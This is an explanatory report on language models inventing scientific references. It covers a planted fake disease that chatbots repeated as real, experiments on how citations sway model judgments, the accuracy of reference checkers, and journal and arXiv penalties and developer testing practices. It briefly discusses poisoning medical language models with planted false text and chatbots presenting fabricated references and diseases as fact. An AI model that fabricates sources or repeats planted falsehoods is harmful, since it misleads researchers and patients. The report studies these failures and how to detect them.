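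This is good evidence that a scanning error entered the models. Where they got it is less certain, because GPT-3 was also far larger than GPT-2 and could memorise more of its training data. The evidence that models then put the phrase into papers is weaker still, because a prompt taken from the damaged articles makes the phrase much more likely than an ordinary request for help with a methods section would. Some of the 22 authors may have got it from a chatbot, but others could have produced it by mistranslation or copied it from an earlier paper.

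### An invented disease

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team published two blog posts and two preprints about "bixonimania", an invented eyelid condition supposedly caused by blue light. She wanted to see how far the falsehood would spread and to show students how information gets from the web into a chatbot's answers. She described the project in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. The preprints were full of clues that any attentive reader would notice. The lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and the methods section admits that the whole paper is made up.

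Even the abstract of *Bixonimania* (2024) contains a clue that the paper is fake. It describes exposing volunteers to blue light with wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, but that range runs from green to red.

Chatbots presented bixonimania, an invented disease, as real. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* quotes answers from April 2024 in which Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Google's Gemini blamed it on too much blue light. Some of these answers were to questions that named the disease. When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, then suggested bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens. She does not report how many conversations ended with that suggestion.

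Then a peer-reviewed paper cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström says this made the models treat the disease as more real, which is plausible, though she gives no before-and-after measurements. The citation would have passed a reference checker because the preprint existed, even though its contents were invented.

The chatbots' April answers probably came from live web search, because a few weeks is very little time for a developer to collect new text, train a model on it and release the result. The chatbots must have relied on the blog posts or the other preprint, since the preprint whose abstract describes the blue-light trial did not go online until 6 May 2024. If they did use search, bixonimania is strong evidence that a search tool can repeat a planted source almost at once, but much weaker evidence about training, which the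 experiment was partly designed to illustrate.

The preprint server took longer to react. It withdrew the work of the imaginary Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024) for fabricated content on 10 April 2026, nearly two years after posting it.

### False citations in a prompt

People also give references back to models, for instance when they paste in a draft and ask whether a claim is right. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) tested how a citation affects the answer. The researchers took about 110,000 true and false claims from general knowledge, science, law and medicine, and attached either a fabricated citation or one with the details of a real publication. They also showed the models each claim with no citation. Another model judged the answers, and its judgments agreed well with those of human annotators on a sample of 1,500.

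The table shows what a fabricated citation did to each model's error rate, compared with the same kind of claim without a citation.

| Model | Change on true claims, percentage points | Effect on false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +22.3 | Fewer errors |
| GPT 5.4 mini | +19.6 | Fewer errors |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +15.0 | Fewer errors |
| Gemma 4 31B | +10.2 | More errors |
| Phi-4 Mini | +3.8 | More errors |
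| Gemma 3 4B | +3.7 | More errors |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +3.2 | No clear change |

On false claims, the error rate fell by 6.5 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 13.9 for Llama. Khurana and colleagues suggest that a citation makes these models examine the claim more closely. But the three models that improved on false claims also worsened the most on true ones. A simpler explanation is that the citation made them more inclined to reject any claim, which would reduce errors on false claims and increase them on true ones. Testing only false claims would not distinguish this from closer examination.

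Citations with real details also raised the error rate on true claims for six of the seven models, so fabrication was not the main cause of the errors. For GPT 5.4 mini, real details raised the rate by 15.6 points, and fabricated ones added only about four more. The journal's prestige made no consistent difference. But many of the real citations were irrelevant to the claim, especially in general knowledge, where the researchers borrowed details from the other three fields. A model that objected to an irrelevant source may have been partly right, and the experiment can't show how models would respond to a real source that supports the claim.

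The experiment used mostly small models and single prompts, so it shows that a false citation can affect a model's answer but does not show that the falsehood then spreads. Gemma and Phi accepted more false claims when a citation was attached, and a user of either model could come away with the false claim, its reference and the model's approval of both.

### An official report

Invented references have also reached government documents. In May 2025 the news site NOTUS found that the White House's *Make America Healthy Again* report on children's health cited seven studies that did not appear to exist. One was a paper on anxiety in adolescents credited to Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, who told NOTUS that she hadn't written it. The White House blamed formatting problems and released a corrected version.

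An official report can spread a falsely referenced claim further than most journal articles can, because journalists, advocates and other agencies cite the report itself and rarely list its sources. Someone who quotes its figures on anxiety repeats the claim but leaves out the reference that would have exposed it. In this case, reporters looked up the sources within days. The episode shows that false references can get through a government's checks, but not that anyone later based a policy on them.

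### False references as training text

Many people worry that future models will repeat today's invented references as fact, which could happen only if the references are in public text, developers train on that text, and the models memorize them. Audits have confirmed that invented references are in public text, and developers collect so much of the web that they are likely to train on it. It is much more doubtful that the models will memorize the references.

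Niimi's results suggest that GPT-4.1 starts to recall a paper only at around 90 citations, and most invented references probably appear in only one or a few papers. A model could memorise the Van der Geer phantom, which has more than a thousand citations, but that reference came from a major publisher's template. "Vegetative electron microscopy" is a partial counterexample because only two articles contained the original error, but nobody knows how many copies of them were in the training text, and the models had the surrounding passage as a cue.

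*Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) cites work by Alber and colleagues that found medical language models vulnerable to deliberate poisoning, in which an attacker plants false text for models to learn. This finding gives more reason for concern, but an attacker can repeat one message many times, whereas invented references mostly differ from each other. Invented references are therefore more likely to teach a model general habits, such as pairing a prominent surname with a fashionable topic, than any particular false title, and models already have those habits.

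Researchers could test the fear that models learn false references from print. The audits list invented titles with their publication dates. A tester could give the first half of each title to one model trained before that date and a similar model trained after it, then count how often each completes the title exactly. The earlier model is needed because a model might generate an invented title without having been trained on it. Only titles that the later model completes correctly more often than the earlier one would be evidence of learning from print.

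## Automatic reference checks and the rules of journals and conferences

Journals, conferences and preprint servers can stop a false reference before it enters the literature. Many now use software to check the reference lists they receive, and some punish authors who cite works that don't exist. The software usually flags many more real references than false ones, so a person has to examine each flag before a penalty can be fair.

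### How a checker works

A reference checker takes a manuscript through five steps.

1. It extracts the reference list from the file. This can fail before any lookup begins. In pilot tests for *HalluCitation Matters*, the extraction program GROBID often skipped the references after a page break, and it found only about 10 in some papers that had 50.
2. It parses each entry, which means splitting it into authors, title, year, journal and any identifier.
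3. It searches for the identifier or the title in one or more databases.
4. It compares the entry with the closest record.
5. It flags entries without a good match, and a person looks for those works by hand.

For the fourth step, Sakai and colleagues scored each pair of titles by counting edits, the single-character changes needed to turn one title into the other:

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{edits}}{\text{length of the longer title}}$$

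Suppose a manuscript cites the invented paper "Caffeine and medication errors in night-shift nurses", and the closest real title is "Caffeine and reaction time in night-shift nurses". Ten character edits separate them and the longer title has 52 characters, so the similarity is $1 - 10/52$, or about 0.81. This is below the cut-off of 0.9, so the software would flag the reference. But an invented title that only changed "time" to "times" in the real one would score 0.98 and pass.

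Comparing the authors as well catches many such cases. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) tested a checker on the 100 hallucinated citations that GPTZero had reported in NeurIPS papers. The checker flagged 94, mostly because the listed authors didn't match any real paper with that title. Each of the six it missed resembled a real paper in both title and authors.

### Why real references raise alarms

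Automatic checkers can fail to find real references. Most search databases of journal and conference papers, but many books, especially older ones, have no DOI and appear only in library catalogues. A work in Chinese or Russian may be in the database under its original title while the manuscript gives a translation, or the database and the manuscript may romanize the author's name differently. Parsing errors can also prevent a match, for example by attaching half the journal's name to the title. For these reasons, *Testing Our Foundations* counted a reference as hallucinated only after repeated manual searches had failed and some of its details were demonstrably false.

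Searching more databases helps only if the checker combines the results sensibly. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 access to Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv and asked it to judge references. The model wrongly flagged 48% of the real ones, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match. Each database lacks many real papers that another has. The paper recommends flagging a reference only when every source lacks it or its details contradict a record, and sending other doubtful cases to a person.

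Language models that judge references from memory are more likely to wrongly flag recent papers. Without any lookup, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of real papers from the main test set, most of them published from 2021 to 2023, and 76% of real papers from 2024 and 2025.

Even people who build tests for reference checkers sometimes mistake real papers for hallucinated ones. Kim and colleagues audited their own answer key and found 27 of these errors in one part of it.

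### Rare fabrications and false alarms

A checker can be accurate on each reference and still be wrong about most of those it flags. Suppose that 0.3% of references are fabricated, and that a checker catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of real ones. Among 100,000 references:

- 300 are fabricated, and the checker flags 285 of them;
- 99,700 are real, and the checker flags 997 of them.

Only 285 of the 1,282 flags, or about 22%, are right. In general, if $b$ is the share of references that are fabricated, $c$ the share of those that the checker catches, and $f$ the share of real references that it wrongly flags, then

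$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{bc}{bc + (1-b)f}$$

Catching the last 5% of fabrications would raise the share of correct flags only from 22% to 23%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 36%. For half of the flags to be correct, the checker could wrongly flag at most about 3 in 1,000 real references.

The false alarms also affect many innocent authors. For a paper with 40 real references, the chance that the checker flags at least one is $1 - 0.99^{40}$, or about 33%. Moderators at arXiv handle about 1,000 manuscripts a day, according to the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (2026). If each manuscript has about 30 references, the checker in the example would produce about 300 false flags and about 85 correct ones a day.

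Tests of real checkers have found false-alarm rates much higher than 1%. Badalova and Mayr ran five checkers on 104 references, 33 of which had problems, from three documents. Kim and colleagues used 1,119 entries, made partly by altering the records of real papers. Both teams counted wrong details as well as invented works. The last column of the table applies each checker's two rates to the example, where 0.3% of references are false.

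| Checker | False references caught | Real references wrongly flagged | Share of flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical checker | 95% | 1% | 22% |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 3.7% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, without search | 48% | 5.0% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, without search | 92% | 16% | 1.7% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 55% | 28% | 0.6% |
| RefChecker | 97% | 51% | 0.6% |
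| DeepSeek-V3.2, without search | 91% | 70% | 0.4% |

A two-stage system gave the best result. A rule-based program settles the clear cases, and a model with search tools examines the rest. Kim and colleagues wrote the rule-based program, bibtex-updater, alongside the test, so they treat this result as an upper limit. The real references in their test were also unusually easy to check, because nearly all came from five machine-learning conferences and were already in a structured format. The figures for HalluCiteChecker and RefChecker are rough because they are based on only 71 real references.

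Newer models do better but not well enough. In *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026), GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 50 of 1,015 real references from PDF files (4.9%) as hallucinated. False-alarm rates for commercial models are also unstable. Between May and September 2026, the rate for Claude Opus 4.7 on the same *HALLMARK* test rose from 7% to 15%.

A high catch rate alone is almost no evidence that a checker is ready for use, because a program that flagged every reference would also catch every fabrication. *Hallucination Detector* reports that its tool caught 94 of 100 fabrications but did not test it on real references.

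A checker can raise far fewer false alarms if it misses more fabricated references. The *Lancet* audit's cautious method had 91% precision, which implies only about four false alarms per million references. A conference that wants to punish authors should use a similarly cautious checker. An author checking a draft should use one that misses less, since a false alarm takes only a few minutes to resolve.

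### What authors must declare, and the penalties

Most rules on declaring AI use are similar. In 2023, two bodies that advise journal editors, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) and the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), issued guidelines that exclude AI from authorship and require researchers to declare its use. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) reports that Springer Nature, Elsevier and Wiley have updated their rules to cover acceptable uses, disclosure and responsibility. arXiv requires authors to report significant use of AI writing tools and holds each author responsible for the whole paper, including its references.

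Penalties vary far more. Machine-learning conferences mostly use desk rejection, in which the organisers turn a paper down without completing its review.

| Venue | How it finds invented references | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Detection software, moderators and readers' complaints | One-year suspension, often followed by a requirement for peer review |
| ICLR 2026 | Automatic checker, with confirmation of flags | Desk rejection |
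| ACL 2026 | Reviewers and a check of accepted papers' final versions | Desk rejection |
| EMNLP 2026 | GPTZero's software on every reference, with flags checked by senior committee members | Possible desk rejection and exclusion of all authors for two years |

Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced the suspension in May 2026. Tay notes that he did this in a thread on X rather than on a formal arXiv page. Dietterich argued that if authors clearly did not check a model's output, "we can't trust anything in the paper". Research Information quotes him as saying that the penalty is a one-year ban, after which the author can post a paper on arXiv only if a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted it.

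Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, later described a milder version to CERN Courier (2026). Authors can ask for reinstatement after the year. Only some must submit peer-reviewed work, and the restriction typically ends after three such papers. All co-authors normally share the penalty, but arXiv makes an exception for people listed without their consent. For a collaboration of thousands, arXiv would leave the main sanction to the collaboration itself.

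Research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026). The volume of submissions supports their doubts. Authors posted 40,000 preprints in September 2026, compared with about 30,000 a month from March to July. On 1 October, arXiv began limiting each author to two submissions a month, mainly to protect its nearly 300 volunteer moderators. 澎湃新闻 reports that Dietterich said arXiv was testing language-model screening but was a long way from using it. The limit reduces the number of references to check, but it also delays honest authors, and a group can evade it by taking turns to submit.

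Conferences adopted their rules after invented references were found in papers that had passed review. ACL, the main computational-linguistics conference, found citations to non-existent literature in over 100 papers it had accepted for 2026. ICLR treats hallucinated references as a violation of its code of ethics, and also rejects papers whose authors used a language model extensively without disclosing it. According to Kim and colleagues, ICLR's checker had a significant false-alarm rate, so it is very important that the conference rejects only confirmed cases.

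EMNLP's rule, as GPTZero announced it, is the most severe of the four. It covers papers with "any unverifiable reference", which includes more than references to works that don't exist. A committee member with an hour to search may fail to find a real but obscure conference paper from the 1980s. The rule is discretionary, so the committee can let an author who cited such a paper explain, but GPTZero doesn't describe a procedure for this.

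The blog post *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) asked whether NeurIPS should retract 2025 papers with fabricated citations or let authors correct them. NeurIPS had not yet settled on a penalty, and its board said that it was monitoring developments.

Journals disclose less about their checks. After the *Lancet* audit appeared, a spokesperson for the *Science* journals said they already used automated tools and had found no fabricated references in their published papers. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) reports that the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* said they had tools for verifying citations, and that the publisher PLOS was still exploring the options. None of these statements includes a catch rate or a false-alarm rate.

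### Whether disclosure rules change behaviour

In a study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in February 2026, He and Bu examined 5,114 leading journals and 5.2 million papers from January 2021 to June 2025. By January 2025, 3,556 of the journals required authors to disclose AI use, 27 banned it, two allowed it without disclosure, and 1,529 had no policy that the researchers could find.

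The amount of AI-written text, estimated from statistical patterns in abstracts, rose sharply after 2022, at about the same rate in journals with and without policies. Three other detection methods gave similar results.

This doesn't show that the policies failed at their main purpose, because 96.8% of the journals that required disclosure allowed authors to use AI for writing and editing. Disclosure is a fairer test, and the results were poor. The researchers searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023, and only 76 (0.1%) disclosed AI writing help. The disclosure rate was rising, but in early 2025 about 40 papers still showed statistical signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it.

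Two-thirds of the disclosing papers came from journals with policies. About 70% of all the journals had policies, so having one doesn't seem to have made disclosure more likely. A proper comparison would need the number of papers in each group.

He and Bu didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy, so a journal that introduced one in December 2024 counted as having a policy throughout, which could hide an effect. They also couldn't distinguish light polishing from wholesale generation. A critic quoted in Bradford's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* blames vague "light editing" exemptions and wants publishers to remove them.

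The study did not count fabricated references. A disclosure rule could reduce them only indirectly, by prompting an editor to check the reference list more closely. Disclosing that a model produced or formatted the references is much more useful for this than writing "we used ChatGPT to improve readability."

### Two retractions

On 6 July 2026, PNAS retracted a September 2025 commentary on immune tissue around the ageing brain. The two authors, from Ariel University and Tel Aviv University, had used Microsoft Copilot to turn PubMed identifiers into formatted references and had not checked the result. Most of the dozen or so references could not be found in public databases. The authors had also generated a figure with AI, which PNAS prohibits unless the software is the subject of the research, so it is unclear whether PNAS would have retracted the article for the references alone.

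Programs such as clibib can fetch the record for each identifier without using a language model. Copilot's exact process is unknown, but the invented works suggest that it generated at least some of the entries instead of looking them up.

The other case involved a paper on 40 years of falling fertility in Hong Kong. A Springer Nature journal retracted it in December 2025, two months after publication, because AI had invented some of its references. The first author was a doctoral student at the University of Hong Kong, and the corresponding author was a professor there. According to 李 and 梅, the professor requested the retraction and gave up his posts as associate dean and in research administration, and the university said it would deal with the student under its disciplinary procedures.

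In both cases the consequences fell on the authors. 李 and 梅 mention none for the companies whose software invented the references.

### Who should answer for the error

Howard Bauchner of Boston University argued in a *Lancet* commentary that authors are responsible for fabricated references, that inventing them is misconduct, and that journals should retract any paper that contains one. Authors sign the paper and know which works they meant to cite. They can also check references more easily than anyone else, since looking up a familiar title takes a minute. Journals have a practical reason to hold authors responsible, because they can sanction an author but have no authority over Microsoft.

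Bauchner's rule is too blunt for cases like the PNAS commentary. Its authors apparently had real papers in mind and gave the software a routine clerical task that reference managers have handled for decades. It was reasonable to expect a correct copy but careless to submit the list unread, especially when most of the titles should have looked unfamiliar. Such carelessness deserves a different response from deliberate invention.

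Sakai and colleagues oppose immediate penalties based on a hallucinated reference alone, since the author may have copied it from another source. They first want the research community to agree on preventive measures, such as giving authors a checker to use before submission. Topaz and colleagues also want publishers to check references before peer review, and to correct or retract papers if false references affect their conclusions.

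A journal could apply that distinction by asking the author for the intended source. If the author promptly names a real paper that supports the sentence, a correction is enough. If no such paper exists and the argument depends on the citation, the journal has good grounds to retract. Journals should be similarly careful about penalizing all co-authors together, because one who ran the statistics may never have seen the tool that formatted the bibliography.

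Penalties give authors a reason to check that each reference exists, but a careless author can pass that check by replacing an invented paper with a real one that doesn't support the claim. Penalties also don't change the software, so the next scientist who pastes in a column of PubMed identifiers may get invented references too.

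## What developers should test, publish and do at release

Journals can punish an author for an invented reference, but only the developer can change the software that generated it. Scientists, review organisations and governments have proposed practices for developers to follow before, during and after a release. Few of these proposals are binding, and some are better supported by evidence than others.

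### Who has written guidance, and who must follow it

The most detailed advice comes from evidence synthesis, which combines the findings of many studies, usually in systematic reviews. In 2024 a group of specialists published the first version of Responsible AI use in Evidence Synthesis, or RAISE. Thomas and Hair report in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)* that the group surveyed the field and later grew to more than 30 authors. RAISE now has 87 recommendations. In *Reporting the use of AI in horizon scanning*, O'Keefe, Eastaugh and Marshall (2026) count 26 for the teams that build AI tools, 11 of which concern what to report.

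RAISE is voluntary, and much of it concerns tools that select studies and extract data from them. Its advice on testing also suits tools that write references, but the developer of a general chatbot could object that RAISE was written for other software.

Cochrane and three similar organisations backed the aims of RAISE in October 2025. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) set conditions for scientists who publish with the four organisations, but could only call on developers to comply.

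The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) are not binding either, and they address researchers, research organisations and funders instead of developers. They warn of invented citations and make researchers responsible for checking every reference.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on their models documentation of what the models can and can't do, but it sets no maximum fabrication rate.

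| Text | Addressed to | Force | Main point for references |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE | Developers and four other groups | Voluntary | Publish every evaluation; do not market a tool for evidence synthesis without a robust one |
| Joint position statement | Review authors and developers | Conditions for authors, a request to developers | Authors justify their use of AI; developers publish tests and limits |
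| Solaiman's gradient of release | Developers | One researcher's framework | Weigh openness against control, and add safeguards at release |
| Model cards | Developers | Custom | State intended uses and known limits |
| European Commission guidelines | Researchers, their employers and funders | Voluntary | Check all references |
| EU AI Act | Developers and companies that use AI | Law | Document a general-purpose model's capabilities and limits |

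Customers can put pressure on developers where the law does not. In 2026 Cochrane invited developers to propose AI tools for a trial and received 48 proposals for two places. Its staff gave double weight to agreement with RAISE and to the quality of a tool's evaluations. Advisers then removed two of the nine best-scoring tools because those two had no public evaluation studies. Cochrane also refused to consider studies it could read only after signing a confidentiality agreement.

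This shows that a customer can make publication a condition of doing business, but Cochrane had 24 proposals for each place, and a doctoral student choosing a free chatbot has no such bargaining power. Cochrane also judged the tools from written material, so its selection doesn't show that developers who publish more build better tools.

### Testing the version that users will get

Meta tested Galactica's citations and then launched the demo at a temperature of 0.7, which Galactica's lead author later blamed for the bad references. A developer can avoid this by freezing the product shortly before launch and testing that version, with the same model, temperature, hidden instructions and search tool. The test should also run through the interface that customers will use. Solaiman and colleagues point out that an interface can hide layers, such as content filters, that distort people's view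 of the model's performance.

Flemyng and Lenkewitz, in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, teach scientists to ask whether a tool's developer recorded the model version and the prompts, and whether performance can change over time. Most of the work of testing is in building the first test. Once the prompts and the lookup software exist, the developer can rerun them after every update. This answers the main objection to testing, which is that companies update hosted products so often that any test soon goes out of date.

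Test scores can become misleading when a developer reuses the same test. Flemyng and Lenkewitz compare two medical students, one who scored 95% after seeing a leaked exam paper and one who scored 68% without seeing it. Thomas and Hair advise developers to keep the examples they use to write prompts separate from those they use for evaluation. When testing a model's references, developers would therefore hold back some topics until the final test.

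### How many references to check

Many developers would like to say that their tool invents no references. The strength of that claim depends on how many references they checked. If a tool fabricates a share $p$ of its references, independently of one another, the chance that $n$ references are all real is $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate that is still compatible with a clean test, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

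$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a tester checks 100 references and finds no fabrications, the true fabrication rate could still be as high as 3%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000 references with no fabrications. In both cases, the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of references checked, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

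The next table gives the size of a clean test and the chance that a reference list contains at least one fabrication, for each of four fabrication rates.

| Fabrication rate per reference | Clean test needed | List of 10 | List of 50 | List of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 references | 40% | 92% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 300 | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% |

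If a tool fabricates 1% of its references, about two in five papers with 50 references would contain at least one fabricated reference unless someone checked them. For a review with 200 references, the rate would have to fall to 0.01% to bring that risk down to 2%.

A tool that only just meets the limit will usually fail the test. With a true fabrication rate of exactly 0.1%, it has a 5% chance of producing 3,000 real references in a row, while a tool with a rate of 0.01% has a 74% chance. If the test finds one fabrication, the developer can extend the sample to about 4,750 references and still show a rate below 0.1%, as long as no more are found.

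The formula assumes that fabrications are independent, but they often are not. If a model has no information about a topic, it may invent a whole list of references. In the extreme case, where each answer is either entirely real or entirely false, ten references from one answer provide no more information than one. The developer would then need 3,000 answers, or 30,000 references. Short lists on many topics are therefore better for testing than long lists on a few.

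Software can check most of the references. If it wrongly flags 1% of 3,000 real references, a person has to look up 30, which takes five hours at ten minutes each. If it also misses 5% of fabrications, a test that finds none supports an upper limit of 0.105% on the fabrication rate instead of 0.1%. Neither problem makes the test impractical for a company that can afford to train or run a language model.

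Deciding which rate is acceptable is harder. Thomas and Hair acknowledge that their field has no agreed level of performance for AI tools, so 0.1% is arbitrary. Still, a scientist can use a published rate to work out the risk for a list of a given length, which isn't possible with a warning that output "may contain errors".

### Different failures and different fields

RAISE calls for developers to use appropriate methods and metrics. For references, this means counting fabricated, corrupted and unsupported citations separately. In tests of search tools, fewer than 1% of identifiers matched no record, but 11% to 16% of the real sources did not support the claims they were cited for. If a developer published only the first figure, users would think the tool far more reliable than it is.

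Taylor also told Lambert that Galactica sometimes cited a general review of the subject when it couldn't identify the right paper. A lookup would confirm that the review exists, but the review may not contain the particular claim.

Counting unsupported citations is slow because someone has to read the sources, but these citations are common, so a smaller sample is enough. If 15% of a sample of 300 citations are unsupported, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way. Checking that sample at ten minutes per citation takes 50 hours of work by people who know the subjects. An AI judge would need less of their time, but two judges can disagree by several points, so the developer should have experts check some of its verdicts.

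Testing by field also matters, because an average can hide a high fabrication rate in one field. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch found that the share of links that failed ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Suppose 90% of a developer's test questions concern computer science, where the tool fabricates 0.1% of references, and 10% concern theology, where it fabricates 5%. The developer would publish an average of 0.59%, but theologians would face a rate more than eight times as high.

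The test should also include topics on which even the leading papers have few citations. Galactica's smaller title model invented far more references when the correct paper was rarely cited, so the choice of topics could greatly change the result.

There are too many fields to test them all, since a clean test of 3,000 references in each of 32 fields would require 96,000 references. A developer can start with the fields named in its own advertising and those its customers ask about most. For the rest, it can state that it has no figures, which is useful to people in untested fields such as theology.

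### Requests that have no answer

A release test should include some requests that have no suitable source, such as a request for the first proof of a false statement, which Galactica's citation tests did not. It should also give the model credit for declining to answer, as Kalai and colleagues propose with their scoring rule.

Suppose a test has 1,000 requests, including 200 that no real source fits. Tool A always gives a reference, getting 760 right and fabricating 240. Tool B declines 180 of the 200 impossible requests and 60 of the other 800, gets 730 right and fabricates 30. Tool A has the higher accuracy, 76% to 73%, but fabricates eight times as many references. If a correct reference earns one point, a declined request earns none and a fabrication loses three, Tool A scores 40 and Tool B scores 640.

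There is good evidence that a model can give many fewer wrong answers if it gives up a few right ones, though it comes from short factual questions rather than requests for references. Refusals hurt users who wanted one of the 60 references that Tool B could have found. A developer may also worry that these users will switch to a competitor that always answers. The developer can soften a refusal by having the tool offer search terms, or a real paper labelled as being on a related subject.

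A tool could also have a low fabrication rate because it declines nearly everything. The developer should therefore publish how often the tool declines when a source exists. Tool B did so in 60 of 800 cases, or 7.5%.

### Letting scientists try it first

Developers don't always know which questions a biologist will ask or which answers a biologist will find absurd. Solaiman argues that developers need interfaces that suit experts outside computer science, because finding a system's faults takes knowledge that a single company rarely has. In his 2022 letter *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*, the AI researcher and teacher Andrew Ng wrote that he would have preferred a more thorough assessment before the demo. He suggested limited-access trials, in which outsiders would test whether the product was useful and the developer would look for ways to reduce harm and document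 its reasoning.

Galactica offers some support for having scientists try a model on their own research before release. Scientists who asked it about their own work soon found errors that sounded convincing. But nobody has compared launches with and without such a trial, so the only evidence is examples.

The trial can be small. If 20 scientists each request ten references on their own subject and the tool fabricates 1% of references, there is an 87% chance that at least one of the 200 is fabricated. At a 5% rate, the expected number of fabricated references is ten. The scientists would have to look up each reference, but they would already recognise much of the literature.

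The main drawback is the time these steps take. OpenAI took nine months to release the four sizes of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, and Solaiman notes that substantial research into social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. Checking a model's references on familiar subjects could take a week or two.

Volunteers who know they are testing a tool will probably check its output more carefully than an author with a deadline would, so a trial can't show how many false references will end up in papers. Its purpose is to find failures while the developer can still fix them.

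### Publishing the rates

RAISE recommends reporting evaluations publicly and in full, including disappointing results. Meta warned about citations in Galactica's model card but gave no numbers, so readers could not tell whether to expect one false reference in a hundred or one in three.

A more useful entry would fit into a few lines: "In March we tested version 4.2 with search on and default settings. It gave 3,120 references in 1,040 answers. Two were fabricated (0.06%; upper limit 0.2%) and 94 had wrong details. Of 300 citations that experts read, 36 did not support the claim. We did not test law or theology." These numbers are invented, but a developer that followed the steps above would have its own figure for each.

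Developers should publish the number of broken links per answer alongside the rate per link. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch found that 8.5% of GPT-5.1's links and 4.2% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failed in their larger set of questions. GPT-5.1's rate per link was only twice as high, but it gave about 46 links per question and Gemini gave about 11. A GPT-5.1 user therefore received about 3.9 broken links per question, more than eight times as many as a Gemini user.

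O'Keefe and colleagues note that companies cite intellectual property and security as reasons for withholding training data and internal processes. Those arguments may be reasonable for training data, but publishing a fabrication rate reveals almost nothing about how a model works. Under RAISE, developers should not use commercial confidentiality to avoid reasonable openness.

A more serious worry is that a developer that honestly reports a fabricated-citation rate of 0.5% will look worse than a rival that publishes nothing. Customers like Cochrane can reverse that incentive by excluding developers that don't publish their rates. Where customers have less power, only a rule requiring every developer to publish would remove the disadvantage.

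Readers may also distrust a figure the developer produced itself. Flemyng and Lenkewitz say one reason to consider not using a tool is that its performance claims rest only on the developer's own validation. Flemyng and colleagues want evaluations by independent specialists where they exist. A developer can help by publishing most of its test prompts and all the references the tool gave in reply. Anyone could then look up a sample of those references without paying for access to the model.

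### Advertising that matches the tests

RAISE also tells developers not to market a tool for evidence synthesis unless they can demonstrate robust evaluations. Galactica is a precedent. LeCun advertised it as a writing tool, and Pineau later described it to VentureBeat as a research project. A developer that wants people to treat a demo as research should describe it that way at launch.

Developers lose only a more exciting headline when they match their claims to their tests. SciWeave's makers advertise "zero hallucinated citations" on the basis of 100 questions. If each answer had ten references, that result would be compatible with a fabrication rate of up to 0.3%, and at 0.3% a list of 50 references would have a 14% chance of containing a fabrication. "No invented references among 1,000 tested" would then be accurate and still attractive.

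A librarian choosing a tool for a university will consider such qualifications, although many customers will ignore them, as marketing staff may point out. A precise claim also gives critics something definite to check.

### Looking up each reference before showing it

If developers publish a rate, users know how many false references to expect. A reference checker that runs before the answer appears can stop many of them from reaching users. Solaiman argues that safeguards work best when developers introduce them with the system, and a reference checker is easy to build in from the start.

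There is experimental evidence that giving models a tool to check citations reduces errors, though mainly for web links. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch gave three models urlhealth, an 83-line Python program, which greatly reduced the number of bad links in the models' answers. The exact size of the effect is uncertain. For GPT-5.1, their paper reports that 0.6% of links still failed but 1.8% were hallucinated, which cannot both be right because it defines hallucinated links as a subset of failed ones. It also reports that 78.0% of links worked and that the program could not classify 19.7%. That leaves 2.3%, so the failure rate probably fell from 16% to about 2%, a reduction of more than four-fifths.

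The experiment relied on the model to handle bad links, which worked badly with the small GPT-5-nano. Developers can avoid this weakness by using ordinary software to control what appears on the screen.

Deleting every unmatched reference would be a mistake, because databases lack many real works and checkers raise false alarms. It is better to show these references with a mark. Three labels would cover most cases:

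- "Record found", with a link to it;
- "Record found, but the details differ", with the differences shown;
- "No record found: check before citing".

Many lists of entirely real references would still carry a warning. Authors would lose a few minutes on each, and they may start to ignore the warnings if most prove wrong. The developer can reduce this risk by searching more databases and naming them, so that someone writing about medieval law knows why so many books lack a record.

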